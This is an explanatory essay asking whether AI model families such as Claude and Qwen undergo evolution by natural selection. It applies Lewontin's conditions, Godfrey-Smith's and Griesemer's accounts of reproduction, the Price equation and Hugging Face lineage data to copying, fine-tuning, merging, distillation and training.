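# Evolutionary Individuality and AI Model Families: Reproduction, Inheritance and Selection

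## Model families and the conditions for natural selection

A model family is the set of AI models that one developer releases under one name, together with any models that other people build by modifying them. Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) are well-known families of large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. People often say that these families evolve, and describe them in terms of generations, ancestors and descendants. For example, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an earlier release as the start of the company's "5th model generation".

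In ordinary speech, saying that a model family evolves means only that its models change step by step. Evolution by natural selection is narrower. It occurs when a population changes because members with certain traits leave more offspring, and the offspring tend to have those traits too. If model families evolved in this sense, a trait could spread because people kept copying the models that had it, even if no developer wanted it. Whether model families evolve this way depends partly on the exact definition and partly on how developers produce each successive model.

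### From training to retirement

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to compute a reply. The weights determine how the model responds to an input, so copying them copies nearly everything that matters for its behavior. In pretraining, a computer works through an enormous quantity of text, predicting each next fragment and adjusting the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. The resulting model can continue any text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using a smaller amount of more carefully chosen material, such as sample conversations, ratings of answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. Fine-tuning is the general name for training an existing model further in this way, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A checkpoint is a copy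 of the weights saved during training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document the company published with the model in April, briefly describes these stages. Anthropic pretrained the model on public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The synthetic data already lets one model influence another without passing on its weights. Post-training then aimed at an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution. Such a constitution is a specification, meaning a developer's written account of how its models should behave. It is separate from the weights, and a developer can use the same text to train one model after another.

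Anthropic tests checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, at various points during training. It also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards for some of the tests, so several variants that will later share one name exist at the same time. Anthropic decides separately whether to release a model. It held a 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos Preview's behavior before allowing wide internal use, which began on February 24, 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic decided against general release and gave access to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

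A developer retires a model by no longer offering it. According to TrustList's directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic will retire that model no sooner than November 9, 2027. Retirement need not involve deleting a model's weights, and if the weights are public, the developer could not recall them.

### What "model lineage" can mean

People use "lineage" for at least three different relations between models, and the evolutionary questions have different answers for each.

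One is succession, the series of releases under one family name. The recurring example will be the Claude releases of 2026, in particular Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Fable 5 appeared on June 9. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as a second product, Mythos 5. Fable 5 adds safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect risky topics such as cyberattacks and cause an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer instead. Fable 5 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 is limited to vetted partners. Counting Claude models by name would therefore give two models for one set of weights. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, again with a Mythos counterpart, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on November 9. Other Claude models, under the names Opus and Sonnet, came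 out in parallel, so the succession is not a single line.

Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by further training the weights of Fable 5.1, or Fable 5 by further training those of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's accounts of training for Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 describe the data, the web crawler and the goal of post-training in almost the same words, and none gives the starting weights. Anthropic's wording does not settle the question either. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 calls the model "a new large language model", while the announcement of Fable 5.2 says that Anthropic has "upgraded" Fable and Mythos. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as updates of Mythos Preview, which could mean new weights or old ones with more training.

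Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1, the date at which its training data ends, and TrustList lists the same month for Fable 5.2. The shared cutoff is only weak evidence that both models came from a single pretrained base, because two separate training runs on the same data would also be expected to have the same cutoff.

Developers, including Anthropic, seldom disclose whether one release starts from the weights of another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual comparison of how much developers disclose, shows that many are reticent about other matters too. Scores on the project's website range from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Alibaba received 26, even though it publishes the weights of its models. Seven companies submitted reports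 on their own models, but the index team wrote the reports for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 itself (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The scores cover disclosure in general, not starting weights specifically. Still, Alibaba's result suggests that a developer can publish a model's weights while disclosing little about how it made the model.

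A second kind of lineage is the tree of derivatives. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and alter them. They may fine-tune the model on legal documents, for example. They may quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, or merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights. The tree branches as people make derivatives of the original model and of other derivatives. Qwen and the models that others have built on it are the second running example. A derivative's weights come from another model by definition, although a merged model has more than one parent and the maker of a derivative may not name its source. Qwen is also a succession, since Alibaba continues to release new versions, and it is as uncertain as with Claude whether the weights of one official version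 come from the last. Claude has no comparable tree, because Anthropic has not published its weights.

The word can also refer to the running copies of one model. A provider loads the same weights onto many machines to serve many users at once. Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, on a single job. A subagent is a separate run of the same model or a smaller one that handles part of a task. Runs of the same model have identical weights. They behave differently because they are given different text, and a run ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged.

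### Lewontin's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) illustrates natural selection with a herd of deer. Some deer run faster than others and so escape predators more often. The faster deer leave more offspring, which also tend to be fast, so the average deer becomes faster over time.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced this pattern to three conditions. He gave one version in *The Units of Selection* (1970) and reworded it in a 1980 essay, which most later writers cite from a 1985 reprint. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes the later wording in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*. In the table, a phenotype is the set of traits that an individual shows.

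| Condition | 1970 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | "Different individuals in a population have different morphologies, physiologies, and behaviors" | There is "variation in morphological, physiological, and behavioral traits among members of a species" |
| Differential fitness | "Different phenotypes have different rates of survival and reproduction in different environments" | "Different variants leave different numbers of offspring", at once or in later generations |
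| Heredity | Parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to later generations: "fitness is heritable" | Variation is partly heritable, so "individuals resemble their relations more than they resemble unrelated individuals" |

A small calculation makes it clear why all three have to be there. Take 100 single-celled organisms, 50 of type A and 50 of type B, that reproduce by copying themselves exactly and then die. Let *p* be the share of type A, and let *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> be the average number of offspring that each type leaves. The share of type A in the next generation is then

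*p*′ = *pW*<sub>A</sub> / (*pW*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*)*W*<sub>B</sub>).

This rule is the replicator dynamics, the simplest mathematical model of selection. If each A leaves three offspring and each B leaves one, A's share rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then about 96%.

Removing any one of the conditions stops selection from changing *p*. Without variation, all 100 organisms are of type A, and *p* stays at 1 however fast they multiply. (Running copies of Fable 5.2 are in much the same position, since a provider can start a million more without changing the weights in the population.) Without a difference in fitness, *W*<sub>A</sub> equals *W*<sub>B</sub>, the two cancel out of the formula, and *p* stays constant. Without heredity, an offspring's type doesn't depend on its parent's, as if a coin toss decided it. The As still leave 150 offspring and the Bs 50, but about half of each group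 is A, so the population is again about 50% A despite the As' greater success.

The two wordings are not equivalent. In 1970 Lewontin required fitness itself to be heritable, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this requirement is too strong. Suppose height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, but in the next generation height makes no difference to reproductive success. The population has become taller even though fitness was not inherited. The trait is what has to be heritable, as in the later wording. This is also easier to check in software, since one can test whether a fine-tuned Qwen model still answers like the model it came from without knowing whether it will be equally popular.

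On fitness, however, the older wording has an advantage, because "rates" can include how fast individuals reproduce. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Both leave the same number of offspring, but type A grows by a factor of 2 each day and type B by a factor of √2, about 1.41, so A takes over. The 1985 wording misses this case because it refers only to numbers of offspring. Speed could matter just as much for open models. A release that people start modifying within days may spread faster than one that gets as many derivatives but only after a year.

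Godfrey-Smith also considers pure culling, in which a disease changes the mix of types in a population by killing more of one type than another while nobody reproduces. He largely accepts the view that culling alone is not evolution by natural selection, although it can be part of it. Retiring an old Claude model resembles culling because it changes which models are in use without any model giving rise to a new one. Customers who switch from one model to another have the same effect.

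Lewontin called his three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" in the later version. The second half of that is slightly too strong. Godfrey-Smith adapts a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Brandon, with two large and two small individuals. The small ones leave one small offspring between them. The large ones leave three, two large and one small. There is variation, the large individuals have more offspring, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, but the new generation again consists of two large and two small. The Price equation, a general accounting rule for evolutionary change, makes the cancellation visible:

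Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E<sub>*w*</sub>(Δ*z*).

Here *z* is the trait (2 for large, 1 for small), Δ*z̄* is the change in its average, and *w* is an individual's number of offspring relative to the population average. The covariance term measures how *w* varies with the trait, and here it is +0.25. The other term is the average trait difference between offspring and their parents, with more weight on parents that have more offspring. It is −0.25, so the two terms sum to zero.

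Such an exact balance would be a fluke in animals. But consistent bias in inheritance is common in model-making, because people fine-tune models in order to change them. If developers mostly built on the wordier Qwen models and then trained nearly every derivative to be brief, the average length of answers might hardly change, despite real selection for wordiness. Detecting selection in a model family therefore requires separating the two terms, not just looking at the trend.

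Neither version refers to genes. Lewontin pointed out in 1970 that a population would evolve whether parents and offspring resembled each other through Mendelian genes, other material in the cell, or culture. He applied the conditions to molecules, cells, populations and species. One of his examples comes from test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added RNA as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and some mutants spread. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Selection acted on these molecules even though they had no bodies and could be copied only with an enzyme that the experimenters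 supplied. So selection can't be ruled out for a file of weights merely because people and machines have to copy it.

Human intentions do not rule out natural selection either. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant, and he does not require variation to be random, though he allows that selection may explain less where variation already tends in a useful direction. So one can ask whether software meets Lewontin's conditions, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has done, and the answer may be a matter of degree. But being able to ask the question is not evidence that selection occurs. Lewontin himself remarked that biologists of his day readily accepted selection on units other than the individual organism, despite almost no direct evidence for it.

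Applying the conditions for natural selection to Claude and Qwen leaves two questions open. The first is what passes from earlier models to later ones and makes them alike, as heredity requires. The candidates are the weights, the training data, the written specification, and the team's working practices. The second is whether a model family is a population, an individual, or neither. If it is a population, selection might act among its models. If it is an individual, it might compete as a whole with other families. If it is neither, "Claude" and "Qwen" are brand names for a series of products.

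## When a new model counts as an offspring

Lewontin's conditions refer to parents and offspring, so applying them to models requires deciding which models, if any, are the offspring of which. This is easy for most animals but harder for plants, and botanists have argued for decades about how to count them. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from a rough definition of reproduction as the production of a new individual that is caused mainly by one or more specific existing individuals and is of the same broad kind as they are.

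This excludes growth, things that arise without definite parents, and the artifacts and waste that organisms produce. A language model is an artifact of the people who train it, but it could also be the offspring of another model, just as a breeder's dogs are the breeder's work and still have dogs for parents. The causal part is harder to apply to models, because an earlier model may be only one of many things that shaped a later one.

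Growth is hard to distinguish from reproduction even in familiar plants. Hundreds or thousands of seemingly separate quaking aspens can be shoots from a single root system. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the dandelions that come asexually from one fertilization are parts of one scattered individual, in effect "a very large tree with no investment in trunk". By the same reasoning, a million copies of a weights file would be one very large model. Exact duplicates can still be separate things, however, and Godfrey-Smith objects that on Janzen's view bacteria would reproduce only when they happened to mutate as they divided, although bacteria clearly evolve.

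So an identical copy can be an offspring, but whether it is worth counting as one depends on what happens to it next. Godfrey-Smith thinks that if the plants that grow from strawberry runners vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their differences, that is enough for Darwinian change, whatever the process is called. When Anthropic loads Fable 5.2 onto another thousand machines, the new copies are all alike and ordinarily nobody builds further models from them, so calling this growth leaves nothing out. A copy of Qwen that an outside user downloads is different, because the user can modify it and make further copies that inherit the changes.

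Repair and replacement are easier to rule out as reproduction. Restoring a damaged file from a backup is repair, since it keeps an existing model going. Replacement produces something new, but only one new thing for each old one. Godfrey-Smith (2018, in *Individuals*) gives the example of metamorphosis, in which most of an animal's cells may die while its body is rebuilt. A caterpillar can become only one butterfly. If nothing in a population ever multiplies, its members can differ in fitness only if the population shrinks. The same limit would apply to a series of models in which each release only replaces the last, even if each started from its predecessor's weights.

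### Reproducing with outside machinery

Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers into three kinds. Bacteria are simple reproducers, which need food and suitable surroundings but divide using their own machinery. Animals are collective reproducers, because they consist of cells that can also reproduce. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves. A virus, for example, has to enter a cell and get it to copy the viral genes and make new protein coats. The boundaries between the kinds are loose, and Godfrey-Smith places mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, at various points between simple and scaffolded in a passage quoted in the LessWrong essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*.

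Like viruses, models depend on outside help to reproduce, and they need even more of it than viruses do. A weights file does nothing until someone runs it. To copy it, a person or a program gives a command, an operating system reads the file, and a storage device writes the same numbers somewhere else. Fine-tuning also takes training software, data and a good deal of computing power. A model working as an agent might give the copying command itself, which would make it more like a virus, but it would still need the same equipment. This dependence doesn't rule out selection, just as it didn't for Spiegelman's RNA, but explaining why one model has more descendants than another will usually involve the people who run the machinery.

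Collective reproducers raise a problem of their own. When a herd of buffalo grows and then splits in two, has the herd reproduced, or only the buffalo? Godfrey-Smith uses three measures to compare such cases, and scores each as 0, ½ or 1:

- Bottleneck (B) is how far the life cycle narrows between generations, at the extreme to a single cell.
- Germ-line specialization (G) is how far reproduction is confined to certain parts, such as the egg and sperm cells of a mammal or the queen and drones of a honeybee colony.
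- Integration (I) is how closely the parts work together and divide the labor.

Humans score high on all three. An oak also starts from one cell but has much less germ-line specialization, because every branch can produce pollen and acorns. An aspen that sends up a new trunk from its roots goes through a wider bottleneck than an oak. A buffalo herd scores low on all three.

Godfrey-Smith adds that the measures do not seem to help with simple or scaffolded reproducers. Strictly, then, they do not apply to a model, because none of its weights or layers can reproduce by its own means. But the reasons for using the measures still apply to models to some extent, more so for B and G than for I.

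A bottleneck matters because it makes development start again, so a small mutation in the first cell can affect the whole body. Copying a weights file doesn't restart development in this way, but training a model from scratch does. Training begins with random numbers, some code and a list of settings, and a small change to the code can alter everything that follows. The concept of a bottleneck therefore makes most sense for models trained from scratch, which are also the models whose parentage is most doubtful.

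Germ-line specialization does not apply within a single file, because copying takes the whole file. But something like it can exist among the copies of a model. The running copies of Claude that serve customers are like body cells because they leave no descendants, while a stored checkpoint is like the germ line because Anthropic can start further training from it. Qwen is closer to the oak, since any downloaded copy can start a new branch.

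Integration helps biologists tell an individual from a group, but it is much less useful for AI models. The layers of a network compute nothing useful apart from one another, so every model would get the top score. Integration could still distinguish between groups of models. For instance, a team of Fable 5.2's subagents divides its labor, although it ordinarily disbands when the job ends, without producing new teams.

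Scores like these also hide detail. O’Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the 2009 book, makes this criticism of the book's measures of Darwinian populations, such as how faithfully offspring inherit traits. Fidelity may differ from trait to trait, and using "high" and "low" instead does not always help. A bottleneck score for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, would have the same problem. The outputs might carry over nearly all of a model's tone but very little of its knowledge of chemistry.

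### Form without matter

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book with his replies, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a case that comes close to copying a file. Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced. A computer program shuffles and combines the two sequences, as their bodies would in making sperm and eggs, and outputs a new genome. A laboratory builds DNA to match and puts it into a human egg, which develops into a child, Hal, who has none of his parents' physical DNA.

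Both philosophers accept that Hal is the offspring of Herb and Alice, but for different reasons. Dennett's reason is that information passed from the parents to the child. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is enough that structure in the parents indirectly caused similar structure in the child, and he denies that the use of a computer in this case makes inheritance in general a matter of information. Dennett replies that getting a receiver to re-create a sender's structure is transmitting information. The disagreement matters little for model weights, because a copied file fits both descriptions.

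Hal has counterparts in nature. HIV is a retrovirus, so its genes are made of RNA. It causes an infected cell to copy the viral sequence into the cell's DNA, and the cell later makes new virus particles from its own materials. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, since the parent fixes the form of the offspring without supplying its matter. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, are a much weaker case. A prion makes other proteins of the same type misfold, but those proteins already existed and only their shape changes. Godfrey-Smith finds it very dubious that this is reproduction, and says that here reproduction shades into transformation.

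The philosopher James Griesemer sets a stricter standard in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance* (2000). Griesemer wants to replace the replicator, a thing whose structure is passed on by copying, with the "reproducer", a unit that ties heredity to development. Godfrey-Smith quotes a definition of reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is the piece that starts a new life, such as a seed or a fertilized egg. So the offspring has to contain something that was once part of a parent and develop the capacity to reproduce.

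Copied weights do not meet the first demand, material continuity. To copy a file between two drives, a computer detects the electrical or magnetic states of one and sets the states of the other to match, so no part of the first drive ends up in the second. If someone trains a model further and saves the result over the original, there is material continuity, because the same drive holds the new weights. But the original is then gone, and the event looks more like metamorphosis than reproduction.

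Treating a model's weights as the material would stretch Griesemer's definition, which was meant to separate real offspring from "similar objects made from wholly distinct materials". A copied file is a clear example of such an object. The argument for stretching the definition is that a lightly fine-tuned Qwen model keeps most of its parent's weights nearly unchanged and starts out with machinery that already works, much as a daughter cell does.

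Godfrey-Smith argues that reproduction doesn't require shared material, since retroviruses clearly evolve even though parent and offspring share no matter except by accident. He grants that material overlap is important in many kinds of reproduction, and that formal reproducers depend on other things that reproduce differently. Griesemer could reply that the virus and the cell should be considered together. The later paper *Reproduction in Complex Life Cycles* (2022) analyzes complex life cycles through the "scaffolded" development of "hybrid reproducers", though it still describes biological reproduction as a material process. Godfrey-Smith's view seems better for deciding what natural selection can act on. A test that HIV fails when considered without its host cell is too strict for that purpose, and it would be odd to apply it to model weights.

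Griesemer's account is more useful for another distinction, between things that develop from reproducing materials, as a body does from cells, and things that an organism builds anew from whatever materials are available. A turtle digs a nest in beach sand, and its daughter later digs a very similar one, but the second nest isn't the offspring of the first.

### Five ways to get a new model

The table applies both accounts to five common events. It assumes that the original model still exists afterwards.

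| Event | On Godfrey-Smith's account | On Griesemer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a checkpoint | Offspring: one formal parent, an exact duplicate | Not offspring: no shared material, and nothing left to develop |
| Fine-tuning a copy | Offspring: one formal parent, with changes | Not offspring: no shared material, although the copy does change |
| Distilling a model into another | Borderline: the teacher fixes some traits of the student | Not offspring: the student is built with the help of the teacher's outputs |
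| Merging two models | Offspring: two formal parents, as with Hal | Not offspring: no material from either parent |
| Training a successor from scratch | Not offspring, unless the earlier model did much to shape it | Constructed, like the nest, although it does develop |

Distillation is borderline because it covers different cases. If the student starts with random weights and learns nearly everything from the teacher's answers, the teacher is a formal parent in roughly the way a retrovirus is. The teacher can still be a parent even though the text that passes between the two models looks nothing like a model. Godfrey-Smith points out that many ferns produce small heart-shaped plants that look nothing like the parent fern, and these plants then produce ferns. If the student is already a capable model and picks up only a style of answering, the case is closer to that of a prion.

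Merging can also give a model mixed ancestry. Some merges average the weights of two models, while others take whole layers from each. A layered merge resembles the champagne grape Pinot meunier, which growers have propagated from cuttings for hundreds of years. The grape's outer cell layer carries a mutation that the inner layers lack, and every cutting preserves the mixture, so an outer cell in a French vine is more closely related to outer cells in New Zealand vines than to the inner cells beside it. The layers of a merged model may likewise have different parents.

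In the rows on copying, fine-tuning and merging, the two accounts differ mainly because Griesemer requires shared matter. For a successor trained from scratch, whether they differ depends on what the earlier model contributed. Suppose that Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 from random weights, and that Fable 5.1 contributed only lessons for the staff. On both accounts, 5.1 would not be a parent. If 5.1 had instead written much of the training data, it could be a formal parent to some extent under Godfrey-Smith's definition. That definition requires a specific earlier individual to be the main cause of the new one, which is a matter of degree. For Griesemer, the successor would still be a construction, however much it resembled 5.1.

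Yet a successor trained from scratch meets Griesemer's other demand, development, better than a copied checkpoint does. The successor starts with no abilities and has to acquire them all, while the copy has them from the start. Animal reproduction meets both demands, because a fertilized egg is a piece of its parents and also has to develop, but none of the five events meets both.

Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5.2's starting weights, so which row it belongs in is unknown. Comparing its behavior with Fable 5.1's would not settle the question. Griesemer uses "heredity" for the relation measured by a correlation between parents and offspring, and "inheritance" for a process that produces it. Turtle nests resemble one another because turtles keep digging them in the same way. Two Claude models could likewise be alike because the same people used much the same code and data each time.

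### Is training itself evolution?

So far a training run has counted as one event in the making of one model. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, treat it as a whole evolutionary history. They are responding to the argument that language models' mastery of grammar without built-in knowledge of it shows that children could master it that way too. They argue that training is "hyper-accelerated, data-driven evolution" and therefore reveals nothing about how a child acquires language. In their scheme, the population is the space of all possible settings of the weights, each adjustment of the weights is a small mutation, and errors in predicting text supply the selection pressure. They admit that talk of models surviving and dying is metaphorical, but they are serious about classifying training as evolution.

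The opposing view is that training is development, a change in one individual over its lifetime. To judge between the two, it helps to look at what a training step does. The standard method is gradient descent:

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*).

Here *θ* is the list of weights and *L* is the prediction error on the current batch of text. The gradient, ∇*L*, gives the direction in which the error would rise fastest. The computer uses calculus to find this direction and moves the weights the opposite way, rather than making many altered models and keeping the best. The small number *η* sets the size of the step.

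Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations", and gradient descent does not fit this definition. Its steps aren't blind, although the order in which the text arrives adds some randomness. There is also no population, because a training run has only one set of weights at a time and each step replaces it. The possible settings of the weights aren't a population of models, just as all possible DNA sequences aren't a population of mice.

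The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. In a population of one, the covariance term is zero, so all the change during training is in the other term, the difference between offspring and parent. Even if we call every training step a generation, each parent has exactly one offspring, as in metamorphosis.

Two of their comparisons of scale are also weak. They estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years to read the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and they liken this to evolutionary time. But that is the reading time of one individual, and evolution takes place over many generations. They also write, citing billions of updates, that models go through more generations of selection than the entire history of life. A line of microbes that divided just once a day for 3.5 billion years would go through more than a trillion generations. Their point about children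 may still hold, because a process that needs so much text is unlike childhood, whatever it is called.

Evolution has a better case in the part of post-training that uses ratings. The model produces several answers, people or programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. In a common version, the developer maximizes the average score minus a penalty, of strength *β*, for drifting away from the model's original habits. Suppose that a model gives brief answers with probability *p* and long ones otherwise, and that they earn scores of *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>. The ideal result of the training is then

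*p*′ = *pe*<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub>/*β*</sup> / (*pe*<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub>/*β*</sup> + (1 − *p*)*e*<sup>*r*<sub>B</sub>/*β*</sup>).

This is the replicator dynamics again, with *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> in place of the number of offspring. If *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> is three times as large for brief answers as for long ones, the share of brief answers rises from 50% to 75%, as type A's share did among the single-celled organisms.

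So the mathematics of selection here describes kinds of answer within one model. The models themselves do not multiply. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro treat ratings as an extra layer of selection, similar to sexual selection, but another category in their essay, learning by reinforcement, fits better. They describe it as trial and error "within individual neural networks rather than across populations of organisms". They exclude it because, they say, a language model does not receive rewards for its actions. That is true of pretraining, but this later stage rewards a model's answers.

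One could also drop the requirement that natural selection involve reproduction. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, examines several recent attempts to do this and reworks Lewontin's conditions along similar lines. This approach would apply to a training run only if the run contained coexisting variants that lasted for different lengths of time. Patterns inside the network might qualify, since some grow stronger in training while others fade, but selection would then act on parts of a model rather than the whole model.

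Development describes training better, though still imperfectly. One thing does change throughout. But development in Griesemer's sense ends in the capacity to reproduce, and a computer can copy a file of random numbers as easily as a trained model. Training affects copying only indirectly, by giving people a reason to make copies, much as a plant that depends on bees must flower before it can reproduce. Training is also not much like the unfolding of a built-in plan. Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro compare a network's architecture, the fixed layout of its computations, to a "digital genome" that limits what the model can become. Within those limits, much depends on the training data, including which languages the model can use.

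Some training methods involve a population. In population-based training, a developer trains many networks side by side, regularly overwrites the worst with copies of the best, and varies the copies' settings. Some networks leave several descendants and others leave none, and the descendants start with their parents' weights. This process meets Lewontin's conditions within a single project. Training several candidates and releasing the best one does not meet them if the developer makes no further models from it, because the candidates are culled but none reproduces.

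## What open models inherit from the models they are built on

Fine-tuned derivatives count as offspring on Godfrey-Smith's account, but Lewontin's heredity condition also requires them to resemble their parents. Biologists measure that resemblance as heritability. *The Heritability of Shell Morphometrics in the Freshwater Pulmonate Gastropod Physa*, a study of snail shells, uses the standard definition of heritability (*h*²) as the proportion of a trait's total variance that is "additive", roughly the part due to genes whose effects simply add up.

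Biologists can estimate *h*² without knowing which genes are involved. They plot the offspring's trait against the average of the two parents' values and fit a straight line, whose slope is the estimate. If they have measured only one parent, they double the slope, because that parent supplied only half of the genes. *Parent-Offspring Transmission of Adipocytokine Levels and Their Associations with Metabolic Traits* used both methods on substances in human blood. The estimates ranged from about 25% for the hormone leptin to about 63% for TNF-α, a protein involved in inflammation.

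A fine-tuned model has one parent and gets all its starting weights from it, so there is no reason to double anything. The slope is

*b* = Cov(parent, offspring) / Var(parent).

Suppose three Qwen models give answers averaging 100, 200 and 300 words, and their derivatives average 100, 150 and 200. The slope of derivative length against parent length is 0.5, so half of the difference between any two parents reappears between their derivatives. If each derivative were instead exactly 50 words shorter than its parent, the slope would be 1. Heritability measures how much the differences between parents persist, so it can be high even when all the derivatives shift in the same direction.

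The estimate requires parents that differ, so it can't be made from derivatives of a single base model, however many there are. It also doesn't identify why parents and offspring are alike. If people who like short answers choose terse base models and then train them to be terser, the resemblance will be partly due to those people's preferences.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for family resemblance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. (Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, counts about 3.27 million models on the site in November 2026.) Uploaders can name the model theirs derives from and say whether theirs is a fine-tune, a quantization, a merge or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained to work with an existing model. Laufer and colleagues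 used these records to link each parent to its children. The links form trees, except where models were merged.

One of the trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models. Granite has 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the fine-tunes and none of the quantizations have children of their own, but the tree still spans five generations. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep. Each tree starts from one base model, so it is usually smaller than a model family. For example, the 0.5B and 1.8B sizes of Qwen1.5 belong to separate trees.

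The study treats a model's metadata as its DNA. This metadata is the short structured record that Hugging Face keeps for each model, with tags such as its license, task and languages. The researchers repeated the analysis on model cards, the longer descriptions that accompany about 67% of the models.

To compare two records, they turned each into a list of numbers, one for each common term. A term's number rises with how often it appears in the record and falls with how many other records contain it. The similarity of two lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

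*S* = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if the terms occur in the same proportions and 0 if the records have no terms in common. The team also tried plain term counts and edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. Applied to both metadata and model cards, these gave six sets of results with the same general pattern.

For this part of the study, Laufer and colleagues kept only the 191,072 fine-tuning links. They excluded merges so that each model would have a single parent, and quantizations and adapters because these rarely have descendants. Because a model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, they estimated the averages from samples. They weighted these samples to represent every pair, so large trees affect the averages much more than small ones do.

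Relatives of every type were more alike than two models picked at random. As expected, parents and children were more alike than grandparents and grandchildren. But siblings were, on average, more similar to each other than to their parent. If mutations were random, siblings would be less similar to each other than to their parent, because each would depart from the parent in its own way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these trees is fast and directed.

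They then followed individual traits. Licenses changed in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances. Among the 20 most common licenses, changes ran mainly one way in 140 pairs, and a single ranking of the licenses matches the main direction in 132 of them. If the directions were random, a ranking would match only about half. The researchers call this one-way movement "drift", although genetic drift in biology is random change.

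When a derivative's license differs from the original model's, it is usually looser. For instance, Google's Gemma license requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms, but Gemma derivatives often carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT license. According to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, such changes often violate the original license.

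Derivatives had a different task from their parents in 23% of cases, and 95% of these changes follow one order, from basic tasks such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly list only English. Their model cards are on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of them contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

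### How siblings can be closer than parent and child

A trait with two values shows how directed change can produce the sibling result. Suppose a base model has a restrictive license, and each child independently switches to a permissive one with probability *m*. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*. Two siblings match if both keep the old license or both switch, which has probability (1 − *m*)² + *m*². The second probability exceeds the first by *m*(2*m* − 1), so siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only when *m* is greater than one half.

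| Chance of change, *m* | Parent and child match | Siblings match |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (about the rate for licenses) | 85% | 74.5% |
| 23% (the rate for tasks) | 77% | 64.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% |

For siblings to match more often than parent and child, the children that switch licenses also have to tend to switch to the same one. If they choose evenly among nine new licenses, siblings match more often only when *m* is above 90%.

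At the measured rates for licenses and tasks, this model predicts the reverse of what Laufer and colleagues found. A possible explanation is that other traits change much more often. Only 5.1% of parent-child pairs on Hugging Face have identical tags, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), so in nearly every pair, one model has a tag that the other lacks.

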